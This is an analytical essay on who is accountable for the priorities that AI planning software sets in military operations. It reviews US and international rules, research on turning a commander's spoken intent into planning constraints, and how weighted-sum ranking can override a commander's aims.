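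A colonel who has ninety seconds to approve forty tasks, ranked using weights that a contractor chose, is in a similar position. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who placed the duty to use AI lawfully on "the human operator and the chain of command" rather than on the software. The question of responsibility has been more pressing since American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran. The official's statement is probably legally correct, but if nobody checks what the operator could see or change, it also fits Elish's description.

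Military tradition supports holding commanders responsible for more than they directly control. A navy holds a ship's captain responsible for running aground even if the captain was asleep at the time. Sailors accept this because the captain trained the officers on watch, wrote their standing orders and could have relieved them. A brigade commander did not train the planning software and may be unable to see its weights. The comparison therefore supports holding her responsible to the extent that she can question, configure or refuse the system. Beyond that, more of the responsibility should fall on the people who bought it, set its defaults or imposed a pace that left her no time to think.

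Some American legislators have tried to tie responsibility to control. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2026 would require designated human decision-makers for what it calls high-consequence decisions, including support for lethal targeting. According to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), these people would need documented authority and "the practical ability to override or terminate the system". Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, introduced six days later, would have the Pentagon designate accountable commanders, The Debrief reports. The ability to override is the more valuable requirement, because designation alone would do little to address Elish's concern. Even so, it helps a commander only with the options the software shows her.

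### What American rules require

Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute, cite Army Doctrine Publication 5-0 for the principle that planning is "commander driven and staff supported". They take this to mean that the commander frames the problem, defines the end state, selects the decisive operation and accepts risk, while the staff does the supporting work, including comparing options.

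The officers applied this division during their brigade's rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. A planner described the operation aloud for about twenty minutes, and thirty minutes later the staff had an AI-written draft order based on the transcript. The brigade did not use AI to determine the intent, select the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. The officers say these functions cannot pass to a machine because of the nature of command, not because of a "regulatory prohibition". They advise brigades to write the limits into their procedures before they face the pressure of operations.

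Professional custom sets this boundary, so a hurried brigade could cross it without breaking a rule. The boundary also leaves the comparison of options to the staff, although the weights used in that comparison can decide which aim takes priority. The officers would prohibit AI from writing the commander's intent "without explicit human validation", which would still allow a commander to read a fluent draft, agree with it and sign.

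The best-known American rule on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and most recently revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the department repeated in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements.

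The directive's stated purpose is to govern autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. A program that recommends sending a brigade's engineers to one town before another is not a weapon system on any ordinary reading, and the directive gives the commander no particular right to see how the program ranked the towns.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 pushes such programs further into planning. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, quotes its aim of "unleashing AI agent development and experimentation" for battle management and decision support, and the strategy includes campaign planning in that work. Liang reports that on the same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The law thus becomes the outer limit on use, so it matters how far the law regulates planning.

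In June the White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The revision is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline was 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public yet.

Under the memorandum's accountability clause, commanders and agency heads are answerable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. A commander who let a program decide which village to leave undefended would not obviously breach it. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, credits the memorandum more broadly with placing accountability "at every level of command".

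### International commitments

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader. The United States launched it, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It calls for using military AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control". Kahn and colleagues also quote its provision that states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and to mitigate automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

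That wording covers an officer who uses a chatbot for mission analysis as well as one who launches a missile. But the declaration is not legally binding, and the duty in this provision is to train people. An army could comply fully and still let a vendor set the weights in its planning software.

REAIM, a series of government summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, has produced similar commitments. The blueprint from its 2024 summit in Seoul states that responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines. A United Nations expert group has also discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Davidovic summarises both processes as calling for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" before or when forces deploy a weapon system, but argues that some AI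 agents cannot meet such standards.

The UN group's provisional text of May 2025 included a duty to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. That September, 42 states said in a joint statement to the group that they were ready to negotiate a treaty from its draft, according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website. The group has a mandate until the end of 2026, but it decides by consensus, so one state can block an agreement.

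The Cove also reports that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and that NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. NATO's principles apply to AI in defence generally, so they cover planning tools, but they are too broad for a chief of staff to use in deciding whether a vendor's default weights are acceptable.

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) comes close to setting a rule on priorities. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Where several military objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A planning tool that sorted targets by speed alone would help its users break this rule.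 The United States has signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

Article 57 ranks targets for attack, but most of a brigade's priorities concern other actions, such as sending fuel to a hospital. The Protocol's more general duty to take constant care to spare civilians still applies to the fuel convoy, but it gives the commander no rule for weighing the families by the bridge against the patients.

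### Priorities set before anyone uses force

American policy requires appropriate human judgement from an officer approving a strike, but it gives much less guidance on the priorities set earlier in planning software. Suppose that on Monday a brigade's software gives speed a weight of 0.6 and danger to residents a weight of 0.1, and therefore ranks the south bridge first. On Thursday enemy guns open fire on the convoy, which is beside houses because of Monday's weights, and an officer has to approve a strike on the guns.

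A commander's power to refuse a strike does not always prevent the harm that bad priorities cause, although a defender of the present rules could argue that judgement at the last step is enough. By the time the commander refuses, fuel sent by the longer road would reach the hospital too late. Many bad priorities also do harm without any use of force by the side that set them. If a planning tool ranks the hospital's fuel below ammunition, patients can die without anyone having been asked to approve a strike.

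The same problem arises with targeting software. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants, described officers as having only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, the important decision was setting a confidence threshold in advance, and a rule about the officer who approves each strike would not cover it.

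CSIS proposes extending the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands munitions and directs the force. This would close part of the gap in the definition, which is usually read as covering only the drone or missile. But the proposed definition depends on whether the software can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would not cover a program that ranks a brigade's aims and leaves people to engage the targets.

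The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the Pentagon a year to write policy for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The bill expressly includes systems for operational planning, and the policy would have to cover override mechanisms, auditability and accountability. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". He notes that ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another's work, and that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its decision.

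The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more detailed on weapons. Liang reports that it would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and that systems keep records of their target selection data and logic. According to NOTUS, it would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement, but Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the same restriction as one on applying lethal force. The restriction would not cover Monday's weights on Bloomberg Law's reading, and even on the NOTUS reading it would cover only attacks.

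Liang wrote in the summer that the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress. Regulating planning tools at all also calls for caution, because a headquarters makes hundreds of small rankings a day and a rule requiring formal approval for each would halt its work. William Bender, a retired Air Force general who favours oversight by Congress, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. A workable rule would probably apply only to the few rankings that impose serious losses on someone.

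### The European rule on emergency dispatch

EU law already regulates AI that sets priorities in civilian emergencies. The AI Act (2024) classes as high-risk any AI system intended to "establish priority in the dispatching of" police, firefighters or medical aid, as well as systems that sort emergency patients. These rankings can determine who lives even when no force is used, for example when two people call at once and only one ambulance is available.

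Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The ambulance service, as the user, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties answer part of Elish's objection, because the law places obligations on the provider and the ambulance service as well as on the dispatcher. A person seriously harmed by such a decision can also ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in it.

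None of this applies to the brigade, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These duties do not yet apply to dispatchers either, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The European rule also exempts a system on the high-risk list from its duties if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. That may be reasonable for software that transcribes emergency calls, but a military version would need to treat the exemption carefully because much of the ranking in a headquarters happens in preparatory work such as summaries and running estimates. Article 14 also concentrates on the people who supervise a system in use, so an ambulance service could train its dispatchers well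 and still rank its callers by criteria that the software company chose.

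## Turning a commander's words into instructions for a planning system

A brigade commander who wants planning software to use her criteria instead of the supplier's must first get those criteria into the software. Planning programs work with numbers, coordinates and lists of permitted actions, but commanders mostly express what they want in speech. The translation usually takes four steps. First, the commander speaks or types, which produces free text. A model then extracts her goals (the results she wants) and constraints (the conditions every plan must meet). Next, a planner, which may be the same model, turns these into a structured plan with units, routes and times. Finally, she reads the plan and corrects it.

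Suppose the commander responsible for the fuel convoy says into a headset, "Fuel to the hospital by Thursday night. I'd rather stay off the south bridge, there are families right beside it. And don't let the escort get strung out." The software might extract the following:

| What the commander said | What the software records |
|---|---|
| "by Thursday night" | Deadline: Thursday, 23:59 |
| "I'd rather stay off the south bridge" | Constraint: south bridge prohibited |
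| "there are families right beside it" | No entry |
| "don't let the escort get strung out" | Constraint: no more than 50 metres between vehicles |
| Nothing | Checkpoint: Phase Line Amber at 21:00 |
| Nothing | Preference: arrival time ranks above escort losses |

The remark about the families is missing, so the program may choose another road that passes a crowded school. "Night" has become 23:59, a time the commander never gave, so a convoy that arrives at 23:50 counts as on time even if the generators stopped at 22:00. Her "I'd rather" has become a ban, so if mines close the longer road, the program will report that no plan exists, although she would probably have used the bridge.

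Phase Line Amber is made up, and a company commander may waste an hour looking for it on the map. The last row is a guess about her preferences. It may be right, but on the screen it looks the same as what she said.

### From speech to a draft order

A 101st Airborne brigade turned a twenty-minute talk into a draft order in half an hour, using software to transcribe the talk and do much of the writing. Twelve hours into the planning cycle, the brigade's lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation, covering terrain, routes, objectives and contingencies. The intelligence and fire support officers broke in with details, which the software also transcribed.

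The brigade completed three orders during the rotation, each in roughly 23 hours, and left its subordinate units their customary two-thirds of the available time. The three officers writing for the Modern War Institute say most brigade staffs are much slower under the same pressure, but they give no figures for other brigades. They also report that the brigade sent its battalions a usable warning order, the early notice of a coming mission, within an hour of receiving the division's order.

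The AI tools made mistakes that the officers consider dangerous. They gave units the wrong designations, inverted phase lines (the map lines commanders use to coordinate movement), and made up plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order. Their travel time calculations were also off by thirty to sixty minutes, which could bring an escort to a crossing after the convoy it was meant to protect. The prose was polished, and nothing in the output flagged these errors.

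The section chiefs caught the errors because they treated the drafts as unchecked. The officers do not say how many errors there were or how much of the 23 hours was spent finding them, and they could not report any that everyone missed. They recommend that a brigade name a validator for each type of document and have strict version control in place before it adopts such tools.

According to the officers, the machine "did not invent the tactical concept" and only put the staff's thinking into the required form. This seems true of the concept, but a made-up control measure is still a small part of the plan that nobody thought of. The task was also easier than it sounds, because the plans officer had already worked out the operation at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without asking the AI for courses of action. By the time he put on the headset, people had turned the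 commander's thinking into routes and objectives, and the software only had to rearrange them.

The staff deliberately kept that earlier work away from the AI, including where to concentrate the force and what the reserve would do, along with the decisions the brigade left to its commander.

The brigade's executive officer also had a tool write questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main effort broke through thirty minutes early. Such questions can reveal an omission without filling it in, so having the model write them is safer than having it write a finished paragraph.

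### Extracting goals and constraints

Extracting a planning program's entries from a commander's words needs to be more reliable than drafting an order, because officers who read a draft may notice a misplaced phase line, while the program will use whatever entries it receives. The first substantial attempt to measure extraction on whole strategies used the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and fight for territory. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, treated commander's intent as a set of goals and constraints and tried to recover both from a player's own description.

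The 230 participants, recruited online, saw a map of 21 territories on which two opponents had already placed their troops. Each participant placed 14 troops and then rated six fixed goals from −100 to 100. For "maximize battles", for example, 100 meant fighting as often as possible and −100 as seldom as possible. Participants also chose up to eight constraints, such as having troops on a particular continent, and then described their strategy in ordinary language. The descriptions averaged 99 words, and the final data set held 1,053 examples.

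The researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to infer the goals and constraints from the description and the troop placements. To make the goals easier to learn, they divided the 200-point scale into five bands. The model selected constraints from a list of 190, and the training ignored the order of selection. Because they had only a thousand examples, the researchers generated 4,000 artificial sets of goals and constraints with matching descriptions and trained the model on these first.

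For comparison, 114 people took a short tutorial and then interpreted descriptions from a test set of 30. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, did the same task from a long prompt with one worked example. The trained model got an average of 2.76 of the six goals and 5.53 of the eight constraints right, compared with 1.87 and 4.28 for the human interpreters and 2.10 and 3.80 for ChatGPT.

Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that their model interprets strategic intent better than the average person. However, the human interpreters were strangers with a few minutes' training, and a staff officer who had worked with the player for a year would be harder to beat. The model's scores are also modest. With five bands per goal, random guessing would get 1.2 of the six goals right on average, and the constraint scores probably include credit for slots that the model correctly left empty. The players had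 entered their goals and constraints in a form before they wrote their descriptions, so they may have echoed its wording, which a commander who had never seen the form would not do.

Tambwekar and colleagues suspect that players used the scale differently, so that one person's 60 meant what another expressed as 90. If so, some of the numbers were less precise than they looked even before a machine was involved, and no model could have recovered a "correct" value that the player had picked loosely. A planning tool that asks a commander to rate civilian safety from −100 to 100 would have the same problem.

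The study is dated, since GPT-3.5 is many generations old and researchers no longer need to train a special model for this kind of extraction. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same university, gave Risk strategies to general models including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku. The model splits the strategy into pairs, each with an intent in plain words and a constraint that a program can check. A search procedure then builds the plan move by move and rejects any move that breaks the current constraint.

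Alrashedy and colleagues scored the machine's troop placement by how many troops would have to move, and how far, to match the player's own, so lower is better. GPT-5.2 scored 0.58 with a plain prompt, 0.61 when it extracted the pairs but nothing enforced them, and 0.54 when the search enforced them. Across all six models tested, extraction alone never beat the plain prompt, while extraction with enforcement always did. Writing a constraint down apparently does little unless something prevents the planner from breaking it.

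The gain was small for the newer model, GPT-5.2, because it reached 0.56 when the researchers only told it to reason step by step. The measure also covers where the troops went rather than why, so it does not show whether current models would recover more than 2.76 of the six goals.

Enforcing a constraint also makes a bad translation binding. In the paper's illustration, the intent is "Reinforce a border to deter enemy" and the constraint is "Place 5 troops on Territory A". The intent does not include the number five, though the player's full description may have included it. If the model added the number, the planner cannot place only four troops there, even if four would deter the enemy and the fifth is needed elsewhere.

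The final check in this system deletes moves that break a constraint but does not repair the plan, so it can leave gaps. Alrashedy and colleagues prefer this to presenting an impossible move as valid, and leave the repair to people or later software. That choice is sensible if the commander can see that something was removed. In a brigade's plan, for example, the check might delete the engineers' move to clear the road but leave the convoy on the schedule. Users in a Risk experiment reported more trust in the system when it showed them the pairs, but that trust would help a headquarters only if the pairs were right.

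### What happens to the things left unsaid

Any spoken order omits most of what a plan needs, so a translator must either leave the missing details blank or fill them in. In *OrbitTAMP*, Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026) tested leaving them blank on spacecraft that fly close to other spacecraft to inspect or repair them. An operator might tell the craft to approach slowly, circle the target for two orbits and withdraw to 50 metres. Another engineer would understand this, but it doesn't specify how long the approach should last or which points the craft should pass through.

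In one system for planning orbital manoeuvres, a language model fills in a form with fields for the sequence of manoeuvres, their durations, the waypoints, the hard limits and the operator's order of preference among fuel, time, observation and safety margin. The model may enter a manoeuvre, duration or waypoint only if the operator's command supports it, and must mark everything else as unspecified. Specialised planning software then fills in the unspecified fields in keeping with the laws of orbital motion, but cannot change what the operator stated.

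The strongest language models produced exactly the intended form for 98 percent of commands, including those in a clipped radio style that the researchers had not used while writing the prompt. A compact model that could run on limited hardware did so for 75 percent of commands, and for 88 percent when a checking program sent faulty forms back for revision.

When GPT-5.6 Terra had to propose numerical times and waypoints without the form, the results rarely matched what the operator wanted. This was partly because the model used up its text allowance before answering on 44 to 69 of the 100 commands in each test set. Giving the same model the form and the list of permitted manoeuvres restored most of the lost accuracy.

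These results look far better than those from Risk, but the spacecraft commands were easier to interpret. Takubo and colleagues wrote the correct form first and generated each command from it with a template, so every command had one correct reading. People wrote the Risk descriptions, and the goals they described were fuzzy. The spacecraft study shows that current models can fill in a form almost perfectly when the wording is unambiguous. It does not test remarks like "I'd rather stay off the south bridge", which leave open how much the speaker would give up to avoid it.

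The system also treats priorities differently from routes. If an operator leaves out a preference or hard limit, the form uses a default value. In the paper's main example, the operator ranks saving fuel above the quality of observation but does not say how close the craft may come to the target, so the system keeps its standard 30-metre exclusion zone. Engineers can probably agree on a safe distance between satellites, and a default protects an operator who forgets to give one.

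A brigade's planning tool could likewise have a default value for danger to residents. If the commander said nothing about it, the tool would use the supplier's judgement of how many people it is worth endangering to save an hour. It would be better for the software to require an answer from a person before filling in a value, at least for the few entries that put lives at stake, since asking about every entry would take longer than planning by hand.

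Instead of using a default, a system can guess from the information it has about the person. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested models on inferring wargame players' appetite for risk and predicting their strategy. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.8 on recognising attitudes to risk but only 42.2 on predicting strategy, and even ordinary human players beat every model by a wide margin. The players were opponents rather than the model's own commander. The models also date from before the summer of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed.

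JARVIS-Bench, the test based on people's daily logs, gives a more recent figure of about 73 percent accuracy for the best model when it also had a personal profile. A guess that accurate is useful for drafting a question to the commander, but it is not reliable enough to set whose safety comes first without the commander's knowledge, because the system could be wrong in one case out of four and nobody would know which.

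### Correcting the plan

The commander can correct these problems when she sees the plan. COA-GPT, an Army research system (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), was an early attempt to let her do so in ordinary language. It gave GPT-4 Turbo short excerpts of military doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of units. Within seconds, the model produced a course of action with a name, a summary and a map of arrows. The user could then type corrections and have the model rewrite the plan until the user approved it.

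They tested it in the strategy game StarCraft II, modified to resemble a battle in which an armoured task force must cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The researchers used the same two corrections for every plan. The first was "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." The second was to send the scout unit alone to one bridge and split the remaining ground forces between two enemy artillery units. For each version of the system, they generated five plans and ran each ten times.

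Each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed added ten points to the score, while each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost subtracted ten. Even without corrections, the text-only version outscored the earlier AI systems on average. Corrections raised the scores and made them more consistent, and the best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert.

However, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods did, even after the corrections. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit one command at the start and could not react afterwards, while the human expert steered units throughout the battle and lost the fewest.

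The test shows that the model could follow a specific instruction and carry it into a revised plan. Goecks and Waytowich make the broader claim that the result aligned with the commander's intent. They interpret the first correction as a wish to prioritize control of the air, but the correction included no reason. A commander might have wanted only to keep the enemy helicopters away from the bridges. Once the helicopters withdraw, a force seeking control of the air would pursue them, while a force protecting the bridges would stay put. Reading the supposed reason back to the commander would have exposed the difference before the battle.

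The system's vocabulary imposed a tighter limit. COA-GPT could only order a unit to move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. Even if the model interpreted the brigade commander's sentence correctly, neither order could express her acceptance that the enemy may escape to the east, or a wish to keep away from houses.

GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about the tools of 2026. The limit on vocabulary would still apply to a newer model, because it comes from the program that receives the orders. A headquarters that wants to know whether its software can follow a priority should therefore check what the planner can represent before it examines the language model that sends the planner its orders.

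### Plain-language orders to fleets of drones

The Pentagon is now trying to buy this kind of translation for use in combat. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the body behind Thunderforge, joined the Navy and an autonomous warfare group in offering up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator". DIU (2026) describes it as software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the autonomous warfare group, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of menus and programming.

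That is close to a list of what a priority statement contains, so the challenge is more ambitious than ordinary voice control. Donovan also said the human has to keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". Companies had until 25 January to apply. They would then face increasingly difficult trials over about six months, and any company that failed one would drop out.

The guidance for applicants includes examples of orders the software must handle, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). One places five craft in a formation and is hard to misread. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", so the software needs a definition of "threat". If a fishing boat crossed the line at night, a sailor would probably look again,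 but the orchestrator would act on whatever definition it had written into its instructions.

The operator may not be able to correct it because, according to the guidance, jamming and terrain are likely to interrupt communications. The guidance therefore requires the system to show realistically when it is in contact and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is a good requirement, and it implies that the fourth step of the translation will sometimes be missing, so the first three have to be right before the vehicles leave.

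A related Pentagon experiment the same month showed how easily the origin of a priority can become unclear. In a video of four drones striking three simulated tanks, the narrator said that the leading drone would "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both statements may be true if "identify" meant only finding the designated tanks, but a viewer would reasonably conclude that the drone had chosen them.

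OpenAI joined two of the teams that the Pentagon selected for a drone swarm trial. Its technology would only translate a commander's voice into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). But translation still takes judgment, because whoever or whatever translates "threat" also settles part of what the vehicles will respond to. Davidovic argues that agents built on language models are the obvious way, and perhaps the only way, to meet the call for plain-language tasking because they can interpret a goal that nobody programmed in advance.

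Google also entered the contest and was among the successful entrants. It withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports.

On 19 November the department announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results of the challenge once it is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). No public figure therefore exists yet for how often an orchestrator misreads an order. The trials would be most informative if they included orders that don't rank the operator's priorities. In the example about Line Bravo, the word "unless" already ranks the threat above the battery, so the software only has to copy that priority. An operator under fire may just say "hold here and save power", and the software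 would then have to handle a threat that the order never mentioned.

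## How a planning system ranks competing aims

Once planning software has a commander's aims, it needs a rule for comparing plans that serve some aims well and others badly. The three standard rules are to add up weighted scores, serve the aims in strict order of importance, or reject every plan that breaks a limit. A commander who says "the airfield is the priority" could mean any of these rules, which can lead to different plans.

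Suppose a brigade has to hold an airfield, evacuate civilians from the town beside it and keep a reserve for emergencies. The staff has scored three plans on each aim, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Plan | Airfield | Civilians | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

All three plans are Pareto optimal, meaning no other available plan is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. A fourth plan that scored 0.6 on everything would not be Pareto optimal, because Z beats it on all three aims. The software could discard that plan without asking anyone about priorities, but it cannot choose among X, Y and Z without priorities among the aims.

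### Weights, orders and limits

Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, gives the general form of each rule. A weighted sum reduces every plan *p* to a single number:

V(*p*) = w₁A(*p*) + w₂C(*p*) + w₃R(*p*)

Here A, C and R are the scores for the airfield, the civilians and the reserve, and the three weights add up to 1. With equal weights, Z scores highest, at 0.68 against 0.60 for each of the others. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, X scores highest, at 0.72 against 0.69 for Z. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, Y scores highest, at 0.72 against 0.67 for Z.

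To find where the choice changes, fix the reserve's weight at 0.2 and call the airfield's weight *w*, which leaves 0.8 − *w* for the civilians. The totals are then:

V(X) = 0.42 + 0.5*w*

V(Y) = 0.80 − 0.4*w*

V(Z) = 0.66 + 0.05*w*

Z ranks above Y once *w* exceeds 0.14/0.45 (about 0.31), and below X once *w* exceeds 0.24/0.45 (about 0.53). A commander who says that the airfield matters twice as much as the evacuation has set *w* exactly at the second threshold, where X and Z tie. She is unlikely to know this unless the tool shows her where the ranking changes.

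A strict order compares plans on the most important aim alone and uses the next aim only to break a tie. Plan *p* beats plan *q* if A(*p*) > A(*q*), or if A(*p*) = A(*q*) and C(*p*) > C(*q*), and so on down the list. With the airfield first, this rule selects X. It would rank X above even a plan that scored 0.89 on the airfield and evacuated every civilian, a ranking few commanders would want.

Under the third rule, the planner improves one aim as far as it can while keeping the others within limits, for example by maximising A(*p*) subject to C(*p*) ≥ 0.6. Limits suit requirements that no gain on another aim should override. If a planner treats the legal ban on attacking hospitals as one more weighted aim, a large enough gain on the airfield may outweigh it. The drawback is that a limit rules out a plan that scores 0.59, however good it is otherwise. If the commander also demands at least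 0.8 on the airfield, no plan meets both limits.

Suppose the commander says, "Airfield first, but do not abandon the civilians." A strict order selects X, and the second half of her sentence has no effect because no other plan ties with X on the airfield. If the software instead requires at least 0.6 on evacuation, X drops out and the software selects Z, which beats Y on the airfield. Z is probably closer to what she meant, but she did not specify 0.6. Any limit up to 0.4 would let X back in, and any limit above 0.65 would leave only Y, so whoever turns "do not abandon" into a number chooses the plan.

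Software can also substitute one rule for another. Ceyhan, who works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, built a chat tool that turns ordinary requests into these formulas and tried it on past courier assignments. When the user asked it to minimise pickup duration, the tool used a strict order. When the user asked in almost the same words to minimise delivery delay, it used a weighted sum with 0.8 on delay, which gave a delay of 288 minutes. The user then asked for the lowest figure possible, and the tool returned the same weights and plan. When the user repeated the request, the tool raised the weight to 0.9 and the delay fell to 285 minutes.

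The tool adopted a strict order for delay only when the user named that method. The figure stayed at 285, so the mistake made little difference in this case. But the user had asked three times for a minimum and got a compromise each time, and only someone who can read the formula would notice that.

### What a weight of 0.6 refers to

The effect of a weight depends on the scale chosen for the score it multiplies. Suppose an evacuation score of 1 stands for 10,000 people, so that Y, which moves 9,000, scores 0.9 and Z, which moves 6,500, scores 0.65. Another planner sets the top of the scale at 20,000, the population of the whole district. Every evacuation score halves, although the plans haven't changed. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, Y now totals 0.45 and Z 0.475, so the software recommends Z instead of Y, even though Z moves 2,500 fewer people.

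In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (2009), Parnell and Trainor, then at the US Military Academy at West Point, argue that the usual question of how much more important one aim is than another is poorly defined. They recommend swing weights instead. The planner imagines every aim at its worst level and asks how much it would be worth to move each one to its best. An aim whose best and worst levels are close together then gets a small weight, even if everyone agrees it is vital.

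In its 2005 study of which bases to close, the Army used such weights to assess about 100 installations with one model. Three experienced analysts with doctorates needed several hours just to set up the matrix for assigning the weights. A brigade staff planning through the night is unlikely to be as careful.

People also find this kind of judgement difficult. In two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), people who rated importance directly gave weights that did not change with the range of possible outcomes. Swing weights changed with the range, but less than the theory requires.

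It may be easier to ask the commander about the trade-off itself than about the weights. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. With weights of 0.6 on the airfield and 0.2 on evacuating civilians, a loss of 0.1 on the airfield is offset by a gain of 0.3 on evacuation, which is 3,000 people on the original scale. A commander who has no opinion about "0.6 against 0.2" can probably say whether evacuating 3,000 more people is worth a slightly weaker hold on the airfield.

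### Compromises that no weights select

Even well-chosen weights on well-defined scales can rule out a good plan. Suppose a fuel shortage cuts Z's reserve score from 0.7 to 0.44. Z is still Pareto optimal, since X evacuates fewer people and Y holds the airfield less well. But the average of X's and Y's scores is (0.7, 0.65, 0.45), which equals Z on two aims and is slightly better on the third. Any positive weights therefore give that average a higher total than Z. At least one of X and Y must total at least as much as their average, so no set of positive weights ranks Z first.

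A commander who finds both X's evacuation and Y's hold on the airfield unacceptable would still want Z. She could get it by requiring an evacuation score of at least 0.6 and then maximising the airfield score, but no set of weights would rank it first.

*Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) illustrates the problem by plotting each plan as a point on a graph of two aims. A set of weights is a straight line that the software pushes outwards until it touches the last available plan. Where the outer edge of the plans has a dent, the line stops at the points on either side and never touches those inside. According to a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), suitable weights exist for every Pareto-optimal solution if the edge has no dents. In military planning the edge is likely to have many, because choices such as which bridge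 a company crosses are all-or-nothing.

The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) adds that weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions. If Denzel is right that language models favour balanced plans, a weighted sum and a language model may disagree more because of their methods than because of the merits of the plans.

### The decision matrix

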